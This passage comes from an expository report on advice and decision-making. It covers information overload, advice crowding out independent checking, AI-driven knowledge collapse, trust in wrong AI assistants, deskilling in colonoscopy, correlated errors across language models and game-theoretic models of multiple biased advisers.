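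An adviser may also want the decision-maker's attention for its own sake. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) find that a platform that earns more the longer people stay should send rare but highly informative signals. Until one arrives, the user remains as uncertain as when she started, so she keeps looking.

### Burying the relevant page

All these readers know what kinds of information they could get from the adviser. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson 2017) drops that assumption. The consumer in this paper can study only a few aspects of a product and does not know which of them matter. Suppose she will buy unless she finds something wrong. The seller would rather not mention the one aspect that might put her off, but the law requires him to disclose it. He complies truthfully, but he also discloses many irrelevant aspects. If she can study two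 items and picks at random, she has a 100% chance of finding the important one when there are two items and a 2% chance when there are a hundred.

Requiring a seller to write clearly does not solve the problem either, because he can complicate the product. A landlord can split one rent into charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in, until no single charge a tenant studies is large enough to change her mind. If a customer will not buy unless persuaded, the seller instead keeps the product simple and explains it carefully.

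Persson cites a Pew Health Group analysis of current accounts at the ten largest US banks, which found that their disclosure statements had a median length of 111 pages. That length is consistent with deliberate overload, but legal caution could also explain it. The evidence that overload harms decisions is more direct. In experiments published in 1974, Jacoby and colleagues found that people became worse at picking the best product once they had a great deal of information.

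Overload can also happen without anyone intending it. When it is hard for experts to approach a decision-maker, only those with good proposals do so, and she can pick any of them. As approaching her gets easier, people with worse proposals join in and she has to start screening. Eventually so few proposals are worth hearing that she stops screening and picks at random. In Persson's model, she receives more and more information, reads less of it, and makes worse decisions. She may therefore do better to limit who can reach her, but this gives influence to whoever controls access.

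### Two summaries that look the same

An official with access to every file could in principle make up for what her aide leaves out, but she would need to know which files to ask for, and she does not have time to find out. By choosing what she reads, the aide can therefore change her decisions without hiding or falsifying anything, and she cannot easily tell his aims from his summary.

In the exam example with an attention cost of 1, the teacher reports false statements as false and everything else as true. Now suppose the statements are policy claims, and the reader is an official who will act on any claim she thinks at least 50% likely to be true. The summary comes from a lobbyist who wants her to act as often as possible. Only a third of the claims are true, so he can get her to act on at most two-thirds of them. If the attention cost is zero, he can achieve this with the teacher's rule.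 An official who checked the files would find the same errors in both summaries, all in the same direction.

The length of a message also does not show whether an adviser is helpful or self-interested. Bloedel and Segal's helpful adviser is brief when a case is clear and detailed when it is not. Their self-interested adviser uses detail to distract, while the prosecutor persuades with a single word.

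The two advisers behave differently when the reader has more time. If her cost of attention fell below 0.5, the teacher would disclose everything, while the lobbyist would keep mixing uncertain claims with true ones. A leader could therefore set aside a day for one subject, tell her aide in advance, and see whether he gives her a fuller account. But an aide who suspected a test could pass it by being candid that day, and the test would use up the time that his summaries normally save her.

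## The view that cheap advice drives out independent checking

An official too busy to read the files can still call an outside expert or send someone to look when a question matters. According to the crowding-out view, good advice leads her to stop making such checks even when she has the time, because they are no longer worth the effort.

Suppose she has to answer yes or no, and each answer is equally likely to be right. Her own inquiry would point to the right answer 80% of the time. Her adviser is right a proportion a of the time, and his mistakes are unrelated to hers. If the two disagree, she should go with whichever is more accurate, so the inquiry raises her chance of a right answer by

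0.8 − a

if a is between 0.5 and 0.8, and by nothing if a is higher. If the adviser is no better than a coin, her inquiry is worth 30 percentage points. If he is right 75% of the time it is worth 5, and if he is right 85% of the time she would never overrule him, so she has no reason to inquire. The a in this sum is her estimate of his accuracy, though. If it is too high, she gives up the very inquiry that could have corrected it.

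Much the same happens when she can choose how much to find out. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, gives a formula for how much information people buy when a policymaker, such as a central bank, publishes some for free. He measures precision as one divided by the variance of the errors. If each unit of precision costs c, and a decision-maker's loss is the squared distance between her action and the state, she buys

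1/√c − (precision of her prior) − (precision of the free information).

With c at 0.01 and a prior precision of 1, she buys 9 units when nothing is free and 5 when she gets 4 units free. Either way she ends up with a total precision of 10, so the free information saves her money but does not improve her decision. It improves her decision only when it exceeds 9 units, at which point she buys none.

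Crowding out is strongest when each extra unit of bought information costs the same. If each extra unit costs more than the last, free information displaces less than its own amount, and the decision-maker's choices improve. Crowding out is also stronger when people want their actions to match. If half of what each person wants to do depends on the average action of the others, each free unit displaces two bought ones, and everyone ends up knowing less. Ui calls the overall effect on welfare unclear, because people lose information but also save what it would have cost.

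### When the boss stops looking

An adviser who works for the decision-maker also chooses how much effort to make. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. Each can work to learn what the projects are worth, and is more likely to learn it by working harder. If the superior learns it, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because some of the projects are disastrous and she can't tell which. She still has the right to decide (formal authority), but he effectively controls the decision (real authority).

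Suppose the decision-maker's favourite project is worth 1 to her and the expert's favourite is worth a fraction f to her. If he learns the projects' payoffs with probability e, then learning them herself is worth 1 − fe to her, which falls as he becomes better informed or more trustworthy. His research affects the choice only when she is uninformed, so he does less of it when she does more of her own.

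Now suppose she becomes busier and her effort costs 60% more. Aghion and Tirole's equations, with simple cost curves added, give these results:

| Value to her of his favourite project, f | Chance that she finds out | Chance that he finds out | Her payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76%, falling to 44% | 24%, rising to 56% | 0.41, falling to 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 67%, falling to 33% | 33%, rising to 67% | 0.44, unchanged |
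| 0.8 | 44%, falling to 17% | 56%, rising to 83% | 0.57, rising to 0.69 |

(His effort costs half the square of his chance of finding out. Hers costs 0.625 times the square of her chance at first, and then the full square.)

In every row she approves more proposals without understanding them. Whether that hurts her depends on how closely her interests match her subordinate's, because her inattention also encourages him to work. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and more checking improves behaviour. In their model, more checking makes the subordinate's work less likely to affect the decision.

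An AI adviser probably doesn't work harder when its user stops checking independently. A superior who relies on one may therefore lose control of her decisions without gaining the extra initiative that offsets this loss in the bottom row.

### Accurate advice that makes decisions worse

Giving up an inquiry does not necessarily make a decision worse. In the yes-or-no example, the official gives up her inquiry only when the adviser is at least as accurate. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) work out when giving up inquiries does make the decision worse. The decision-maker gets free advice from an AI system with no interests of its own, then buys as much further information as she thinks worthwhile. They separate the quality of her final decision from her net payoff, which also counts the cost of her inquiries.

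Their condition concerns how the average quality of her decisions depends on what she believes before she inquires, given that she then gathers the information she finds worthwhile. Advice moves her from her original belief to one of several possible beliefs that average to it. If decision quality is a convex function of belief, its average over those possible beliefs is at least as high as its value at the original one, so no advice can lower it. If the function is not convex, there is some starting belief at which an accurate signal with only two messages makes her decisions worse.

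With two states, quality is always convex, whatever the actions, the payoffs or the cost of information, as long as that cost is in the same broad class that Matysková and Montes use. With three states, it may not be. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Treatment is worth 1 to mild cases and 3 to severe ones, but does 3 units of harm to patients with a contraindication. She can order tests, which cost more the more uncertainty they remove. Then she gets an AI system that identifies every severe case without error. The treatment rates without AI given below follow from the paper's figures.

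| Kind of patient | Share of patients | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 44% | 0% |
| Contraindicated | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 86% | 100% |

Without the AI, testing is worthwhile because it finds mild and severe cases together. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, finding the mild ones does not justify the effort of testing, so the doctor stops testing and treats only the severe cases. The average benefit to patients falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. The doctor's net payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.30 because she avoids testing effort equivalent to 0.244. The system would be an improvement for someone who bore both the effort and the health consequences, but patients bear only the consequences and would be right to object.

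The AI system also cuts the number of treatments from 23 to 10 per 100 patients, and none of the information it provides is false. An insurer that wanted fewer treatments could get them by supplying the system.

More informative advice can therefore make decisions worse. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice is harmful, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it, until full revelation gives the best possible decisions. They also find many cases in which advice cannot do harm. When the task is to categorize cases correctly, and information has the entropy cost from the courtroom example, advice never lowers decision quality if all categories matter equally or if there are only three. With four categories of unequal importance, advice can lower it, because a routine category draws attention away from serious ones.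 In their example, the loss is under 1%.

### When everybody relies on the same advice

The doctor's tests affect only her own patients, but inquiry often produces knowledge that other people can use. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. People who make the effort to learn about their own case also add a little to the community's shared general knowledge. They don't count this benefit to others, a learning externality, when deciding how hard to work. General knowledge also goes out of date and needs constant renewal.

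In the model, an AI system gives each person advice about her own case, which substitutes for her effort. General knowledge complements effort, because a careful examination is more useful to someone who knows how the disease works. Better AI advice therefore improves today's decisions but reduces effort. Less effort slowly reduces general knowledge, which makes effort less worthwhile.

The table shows the results of applying their equations to an example in which a decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general question and her own case right. Each row gives the community's long-run state.

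| Chance of judging one's own case correctly with no effort | Effort, compared with no AI | Chance of getting the general question right | Decisions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 100% | 94% | 68% |
| 89% | 31% | 86% | 76% |
| 97% | 5% | 67% | 65% |
| 99.9% | under 0.1% | 26% | 26% |

(In the paper's notation, α = 2, ΔX = 1, I = 10, σ² = 1, Σ² = 0.1, and both learning rates are 1.)

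Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare rises and then falls as AI advice becomes more accurate, provided that people know enough about their own cases to begin with. If effort is weak from the start, welfare may only fall. Very accurate advice does harm because it improves judgments of individual cases only slightly while greatly reducing shared knowledge. Each person is still right to accept the advice, since refusing it would do almost nothing to preserve shared knowledge and would make her own decision worse.

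In this example general knowledge shrinks gradually as the AI improves, but it can collapse suddenly if the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. When general knowledge is very scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter, but with an elasticity of 6 it cuts the effort people actually make to an eighth. A small stock then dwindles to nothing, while a large enough one can sustain itself. As the AI improves, the stock needed to avoid collapse grows, and beyond a tipping point no stock is large enough.

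Acemoglu and colleagues also find that in very large communities, the accuracy that maximizes welfare is a fixed fraction of the accuracy that causes collapse. Where such a collapse is possible, that fraction is at least 80%, so a regulator aiming for the best outcome would have a narrow margin for error. They suggest deliberately making AI recommendations less precise, and find that better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare.

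The basic model assumes that AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge, which is hard to accept in fields where it makes discoveries. Acemoglu and colleagues cite protein design as an example of AI extending human knowledge. When they let AI produce general knowledge, some of that knowledge remains even in the worst outcome, and their other conclusions hold as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human learning. It is also unclear how common an elasticity above 4 is. They expect it to be lower in professions such as medicine, where required training keeps effort from falling too far. As evidence that shared knowledge is already being harmed, they cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, after people turned to AI for the same help.

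### Saving effort and losing the ability

An official who stops inquiring because her adviser is good loses nothing if she can resume at any time. If he became worse or she began to distrust him, she could go back to her own sources as easily as before. Her ability to check would still restrain him, just as the judge's ability to order an inquiry restrained the prosecutor even though the judge never ordered one.

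If an official loses the ability to inquire, checking becomes harder for her and her adviser can persuade her with weaker evidence, as the prosecutor could persuade the judge once the judge's investigators had left. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this can happen even to an official who has kept up her own skills, if the general knowledge she needs has come from other people's inquiries.

Neither official checks while the advice is available, so an observer can tell them apart only by taking the advice away and seeing how well each one manages.

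### Whether free information stops people buying more

Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues tested part of the theory in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* with 72 students, mainly from a university in Guatemala, and 84 in the United States. Each student had to guess whether a jar was red or blue. A red jar held 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and a blue jar held 60 blue and 40 red. Everybody saw four balls drawn from the jar for free and could pay to see up to five more. Some students saw all four free balls before deciding whether to buy more, some saw two before and two after, and some saw all four after.

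When the balls they had already seen were evenly split, students bought less if more free ones were on the way, which is ordinary crowding out. When the balls were lopsided, the promise of more free ones made students buy more. This second result comes from comparing students who had seen three balls of one colour and one of the other, with no more to come, with students who had seen two of the same colour, with two still to come. Both groups should have been 69% sure which jar the balls came from. In the main comparison, 34.5% of the first group and 53.5% of the second bought at least one ball. When the same students faced both situations, the figures were 31.3% and 40.8%.

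Information that will arrive later can make it worthwhile to buy a little more now. A student who has seen three red balls and one blue must buy at least three more before her guess could change, which is rarely worth the price. But if she has seen two red balls and has two still to come, a single extra ball might decide her guess.

So crowding out depends partly on when the advice comes. An official who first gets a fairly confident answer from a chatbot is like the student with three red balls, to whom a little checking seems pointless. If she knows the answer will come later, she has more reason to check for herself first. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that she will decide better. In the lopsided cases, students who bought more guessed no more accurately, as the theory predicts. The free balls were also honest, and the students knew exactly how reliable they were.

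### Relying on an assistant that is wrong

People seldom know how reliable an AI system is, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they find out. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students switched to its answer on the fifth question, which was one they had been unsure about in the first two experiments and one they had been both confident and right about in the third.

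| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Unsure, told the right answers as they went | Unsure, not told | Confident, told | Confident, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Students' trust started high, and only evidence of mistakes reduced it. Those who learned the right answer after each question trusted a bad assistant less, though most of those who were unsure still followed one that had just been wrong four times in a row. Students who did not learn the answers treated good and bad assistants alike, since the gap between 38% and 48% is too small to mean anything.

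The feedback is independent information because it did not come through the assistant. An official who has given up her other sources is like the students who got no feedback. If her adviser is getting worse, she cannot notice, so the estimate that led her to stop checking never changes. This makes the loss of independent checking harder to reverse than the theory of saved effort implies.

Feedback can also help an adviser who intends to mislead someone once, because a proven record makes bad advice more persuasive. In the third experiment, an assistant that students had seen be right four times persuaded 67% of them to give up a correct answer they had been confident about, compared with 38% when they had no proof of its record.

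The students' own knowledge gave them some protection. Across the first two experiments, on the first question they discussed, which they had been confident about, the assistant won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Being right gave it no such advantage on questions where they were unsure. All the participants were undergraduates, their answers had no important consequences, and they were not allowed to look anything up. The experiments therefore measure trust in advice and cannot show whether advice stops people from checking when they could.

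Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that some of this reliance is rational. Suppose a person gains γ from a right decision, loses β from a wrong one and bears an effort cost of λ if she works out the answer herself. She should accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's accuracy ≥ her accuracy − λ/(γ + β).

If γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.2, she accepts answers from an AI that is right 75% of the time even though she would be right 85% of the time on her own. The gap shrinks as the stakes rise, and it disappears if her employer pays her a bonus of λ divided by her own accuracy for each correct answer she works out herself.

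In an experiment, 180 people, divided into three groups, had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. An AI system suggested an answer for each image and indicated how confident it was. The most anyone could earn was the same in every group.

| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per right answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
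| 3p, plus 3p if solved independently | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p if solved independently when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance, but only the targeted one improved accuracy, and by only one percentage point overall. People earning the fixed bonus chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. Some of these answers must have been honest agreement, but several participants said they were doing it to collect the bonus. An organisation that required its staff to record independent checks might likewise find that they recorded many but carried out very few.

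### What happens when the AI is taken away

Engineers worried about lost skills long before chatbots. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Later research documented automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have the same effect on the people meant to oversee them. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns how people behave while the system is running.

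The most direct evidence on lost ability comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks for them. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, looking only at procedures done without it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a relative fall of about a fifth. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which describes the study, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. It points out that nobody assigned patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall.

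Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The study measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
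|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was gone, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, so a modest change in their skill would have been hard to detect. The study is stronger than the Polish one because it followed the same doctors through a planned sequence, but it also lacked random assignment.

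AI may even build skill if people start using it early enough. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with the software did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study used past records and covered only six doctors. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar result from customer service, where AI helped staff by giving them background on the problem they were handling.

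Together, the colonoscopy studies do not establish that a few months of using AI destroys an expert's ability. They also provide little evidence about officials who go years without doing the work at all, because the doctors studied kept performing colonoscopies throughout.

### Ministers who consult chatbots

Some officials already take advice from AI. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom-of-information law. His questions included why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department said the chatbot did not replace advice from officials.

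In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used chatbots for a second opinion, for example to ask what others had done or whether the government should do the complete opposite. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. That October, *Business Insider* reported that William Taylor, a US general commanding troops in South Korea, was using a chatbot to help him make decisions.

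None of the three is known to have dropped another source. The cases are weak evidence either way, because a minister rarely decides to dismiss an adviser in favour of a chatbot. Crowding out would more probably mean that nobody commissions a study or calls an outside expert, and neither omission leaves a record.

The effect also depends on what the decision-maker asks. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, general knowledge makes a person's own effort more valuable, while a recommendation for their particular case makes it less valuable. Asking a chatbot what other governments have tried, as Kristersson said he did, may help a prime minister ask his staff better questions, but asking it what to decide gives him less reason to question them. If his staff used the same chatbot to draft their briefing, his second opinion may also only repeat what they told him.

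## The view that a second adviser can do the work of one's own information

When Kristersson asks a chatbot for a second opinion, he gets something like independent information, because the answer does not come through his staff. How much it adds depends on whether the chatbot makes the same mistakes as his staff. A human second adviser also has their own interests, and either adviser may change their advice after learning about the other.

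### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose for now that all the advisers are honest and merely make mistakes. Each one's estimate equals the truth plus an error with an average of zero and a variance of s², and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of r. The decision-maker averages the estimates of n advisers. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

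s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If r is zero, this shrinks towards zero as she adds advisers. Otherwise it never falls below rs². Two independent advisers bring it down to s²/2, so at r = 0.5 any number of advisers reduces it no further than two independent ones do. In the table, s² is 1.

| Number of advisers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
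| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The last column uses a figure for AI models from Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Spiro asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, which makes three of them equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

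The figure of 0.77 is probably too high for this purpose, because Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two perfect forecasters who both gave heads a 50% chance would have identical errors however the coin landed. The models are also old.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first problem by using multiple-choice questions. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Someone who consults the two best models available may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

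Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such results depend on how often one expects independent models to agree. Two models that pass easy questions and fail hard ones will often agree even if nothing else connects them. When Jo and colleagues allow for difficulty, much of the extra agreement disappears, and some pairs of models seem to agree less than independent ones would. But they have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models have the same blind spot, the questions they fail because of it will look hard.

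An official deciding whether to ask a second model does not need to settle this dispute, because a second model that gives the same wrong answer as the first has not helped her, whatever the reason. The reason matters more when she is deciding whether to ask a person instead. A person may also fall for a tempting wrong answer, but is less likely to share a quirk of the models' training.

The person must also not have got the answer from the same model. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

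### Counting the same evidence twice

A decision-maker who knows how much her sources overlap can allow for it. Experiments have found that people often fail to do so, an error economists call correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out how much this error worsens the decisions of someone who combines her own evidence with an AI system's.

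Their measure of overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If she treats the AI's evidence as entirely new, her expected loss is

1/T + 2λa/T²,

where a is the precision of the AI's evidence and T is the sum of that, the precision of her own evidence and the precision of her prior. In the example below all three are 1, so her loss without the AI is 0.500.

| Share of the AI's evidence she already has | Loss if she allows for the overlap | Loss if she ignores it |
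|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.375 | 0.378 |
| 50% | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| 80% | 0.474 | 0.511 |

In the bottom row, she would do better without the AI. When it agrees with her, she becomes more confident, though its evidence mostly repeats what she already knew. Amin and colleagues prove that this kind of harm occurs only when the overlap is above one half and the AI's evidence is fairly weak. With an 80% overlap and her evidence as in the example, the AI helps only if its precision is above 1.2.

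The same calculation applies if her initial evidence is a first adviser's report. A minister whose staff and chatbot have read the same articles may therefore become too sure of the staff's view, and end up worse off than if she had not asked the chatbot.

### Advisers with like and opposed biases

Advisers with a stake in the decision may also distort their advice. In the cheap-talk example at the start of the report, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 could tell the decision-maker only whether the state was above 0.3, and her expected loss was 0.031. Suppose she adds a second adviser who also knows the state but wants her number to be 0.1 below it.

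There is then an equilibrium in which the first adviser says whether the state is above 0.2 and the second says whether it is above 0.8. The decision-maker chooses 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 accordingly. In state 0.2 the first adviser wants 0.3, which is equally far from 0.1 and 0.5, so he is indifferent between them and willing to report honestly. The second adviser is in the same position at 0.8. Her expected loss falls to 0.019.

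A second adviser who shares the first one's upward bias cannot add a cut-off in this way. Whichever adviser reports on the cut-off, each interval must still be 0.4 longer than the one below it, and three such intervals do not fit between 0 and 1.

Krishna and Morgan proved a general version of this contrast in 2001, for two advisers who know the state and speak in turn. Consulting the second adviser never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even advisers with opposite biases do not reveal everything in one round, though they may if the decision-maker allows a rebuttal.

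A second adviser's value as a check depends on whether the advisers report at the same time or in turn. Suppose both want the decision-maker to choose a higher number than is best for her. If they report at the same time, she can act on the lower report. Neither adviser can then raise her choice by exaggerating alone, so both might as well be honest. If they report in turn, the second has no reason to correct a slight exaggeration by the first, because he prefers the result. Acting on the lower report works only if the advisers cannot coordinate.

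#### Asking each adviser about what he does not care to distort

Battaglini showed in 2002 that two biased advisers can reveal everything they know when the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a finance minister has to set spending on hospitals and on roads. Her health adviser wants hospital spending 0.1 above the right level, but wants the right amount for roads. Her transport adviser wants road spending 0.1 above the right level, but wants the right amount for hospitals. If both know the right amounts, she can ask the health adviser only about roads and the transport adviser only about hospitals. Each wants the right amount in the area he is asked about, so both tell the truth.

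The method does not require an adviser to be biased on one subject and neutral on the other, as few are. An adviser who wants more of both can still be neutral about some trade-off between them. The minister lets him influence her decision only along that trade-off and relies on the other adviser for the rest. The method works unless the two advisers' biases lie along the same line.

One difficulty is that both advisers gain if they collude. Suppose each agrees to overstate the other's budget by 0.05. Hospital spending is then closer to the health adviser's ideal, but road spending is slightly too high for him. His loss falls from 0.1², or 0.010, to 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005. The transport adviser gains equally, and the minister's loss rises from zero to 0.005.

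The method also requires perfectly informed advisers. If they are only roughly informed, and hospital needs tend to be high where road needs are high, the minister will want to use the report on roads to improve her estimate for hospitals. That gives the health adviser a reason to overstate the need for roads. Limits on which plans are possible cause a different problem, because two reports may add up to more than the whole budget. The minister must then choose some other plan, which one of the advisers may prefer to the outcome of honest reports.

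### When advisers can investigate or show evidence

Under Bayesian persuasion, opposed advisers can do even more for the decision-maker. In the courtroom example, a prosecutor facing an uninformed judge got 60 convictions per 100 defendants, though only 30 were guilty. If a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal can also order any investigation he likes, he will look further into the 60 defendants the judge is about to convict, because clearing the 30 innocent ones gains him 30 acquittals.

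If the defense lawyer left the judge thinking that some group of defendants was probably innocent, the prosecutor would investigate that group further to find the guilty ones. The two stop investigating only when the judge knows the truth in every case. She then gets all 100 verdicts right instead of 70, without investigating anything herself. A second prosecutor need not change anything, because neither prosecutor wants to reveal more than the first did alone.

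Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) showed that adding advisers cannot reduce the information they jointly reveal if any adviser can add whatever he likes to what the others disclose. Li and Norman (2018) showed that this result can fail if advisers act in turn, must run separate and unrelated tests, or choose their investigations at random.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study advisers who can show or withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If showing and hiding evidence are both costless, each adviser discloses what he would if he were alone, so a second adviser can only help the decision-maker. If showing evidence is costly, a second adviser can leave the decision-maker worse off.

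Suppose a firm wants a regulator to believe its product is safe, and its payoff is the probability she assigns to that, which starts at 0.5. The firm has a study that is right 80% of the time, and publishing it lowers the firm's payoff by 0.55. If the regulator has no other source, there is an equilibrium in which the firm publishes only favourable studies, so she takes silence to mean an unfavourable one and puts the probability of safety at 0.2. Publishing a favourable study raises this to 0.8, and the gain of 0.60 is more than the 0.55 the firm loses by publishing. Her judgement is then right 80% of the time.

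Now suppose the regulator will also hear from a second source that is right 70% of the time. A firm with a favourable study expects this source to support it, which would on average raise her belief after silence from 0.2 to about 0.27. Publishing now gains the firm only 0.53, so it stays silent. The regulator then learns nothing from its silence and must rely on the second source, so she is right only 70% of the time.

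The general result behind this example is that anyone with private evidence expects further information to move other people's beliefs towards his own. An adviser with good evidence can therefore save himself the trouble of showing it. This holds whether the further information comes from another adviser or from the decision-maker's own inquiries, and a second adviser can discourage the first from showing his evidence even if their biases are opposed.

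The effect is reversed if the adviser bears a cost for hiding evidence. Kartik and colleagues find that a second adviser then makes the first disclose more, because an adviser with bad news expects other sources to expose it and so has less to gain by concealing it. One of their examples of such a cost is the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. Whether extra sources help a regulator can therefore depend on whether a rule punishes concealment.

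A decision-maker cannot ignore a second adviser's evidence the way she can ignore cheap talk. The regulator would do better if she could promise not to listen to the second source, but once the firm has stayed silent she will want to hear it.

### Choosing between a loyal adviser and a well-informed one

In the models of Krishna and Morgan and of Battaglini, advisers know the state exactly. Austen-Smith (1993) had already studied a legislature advised by imperfectly informed committees. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) also assume that advisers have imperfect information, and use this assumption to study whom a leader should consult.

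In their model, the state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each person's evidence is a single yes or no, with the chance of a yes equal to the state. If a leader hears k results, y of them yes, her best estimate of the state is (y + 1)/(k + 2). An adviser who falsely reports a yes raises her decision by 1/(k + 2). He gains from this if the rise is less than twice his bias, so he is honest only if his bias is at most 1/(2(k + 2)).

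| What the leader hears | Largest bias at which advisers stay honest | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Her own evidence only | none consulted | 0.056 |
| Her own and one adviser's | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Her own and two advisers' | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| Her own and eight advisers' | 0.045 | 0.015 |

Each extra honest adviser makes the others less likely to be honest, because other information makes a lie less likely to push the decision too far. The mayor's survey made her engineer dishonest for the same reason. If she has two advisers with a bias of 0.11, each would be honest if she consulted him alone, but they will not both be honest if she consults them together. Migrow and colleagues suspect that advisers who care about their reputations would behave differently, because she could check their reports against each other.

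Suppose the leader can consult a loyalist, an expert or both. The loyalist has a small bias, say 0.05, but his evidence gives the wrong reading one time in ten. The expert's evidence is as good as the leader's own, and his bias is larger. Applying their formulas to this case, and taking the cost of consulting anyone as negligible, gives the following choices:

| Expert's bias | Whom she should consult | Leader's expected loss |
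|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.110 | Both | 0.037 |
| 0.110 to 0.125 | The expert only | 0.042 |
| Above 0.125 | The loyalist only | 0.047 |

As the expert's views move away from the leader's, she first dismisses the loyalist, whose views have not changed. Keeping the loyalist would make the expert dishonest, and the expert's evidence is more valuable. When the expert's bias passes 0.125, he is dishonest even as the only adviser, so she dismisses him and brings the loyalist back. Migrow and colleagues find the same pattern when evidence can take many values and when advisers can randomise what they say.

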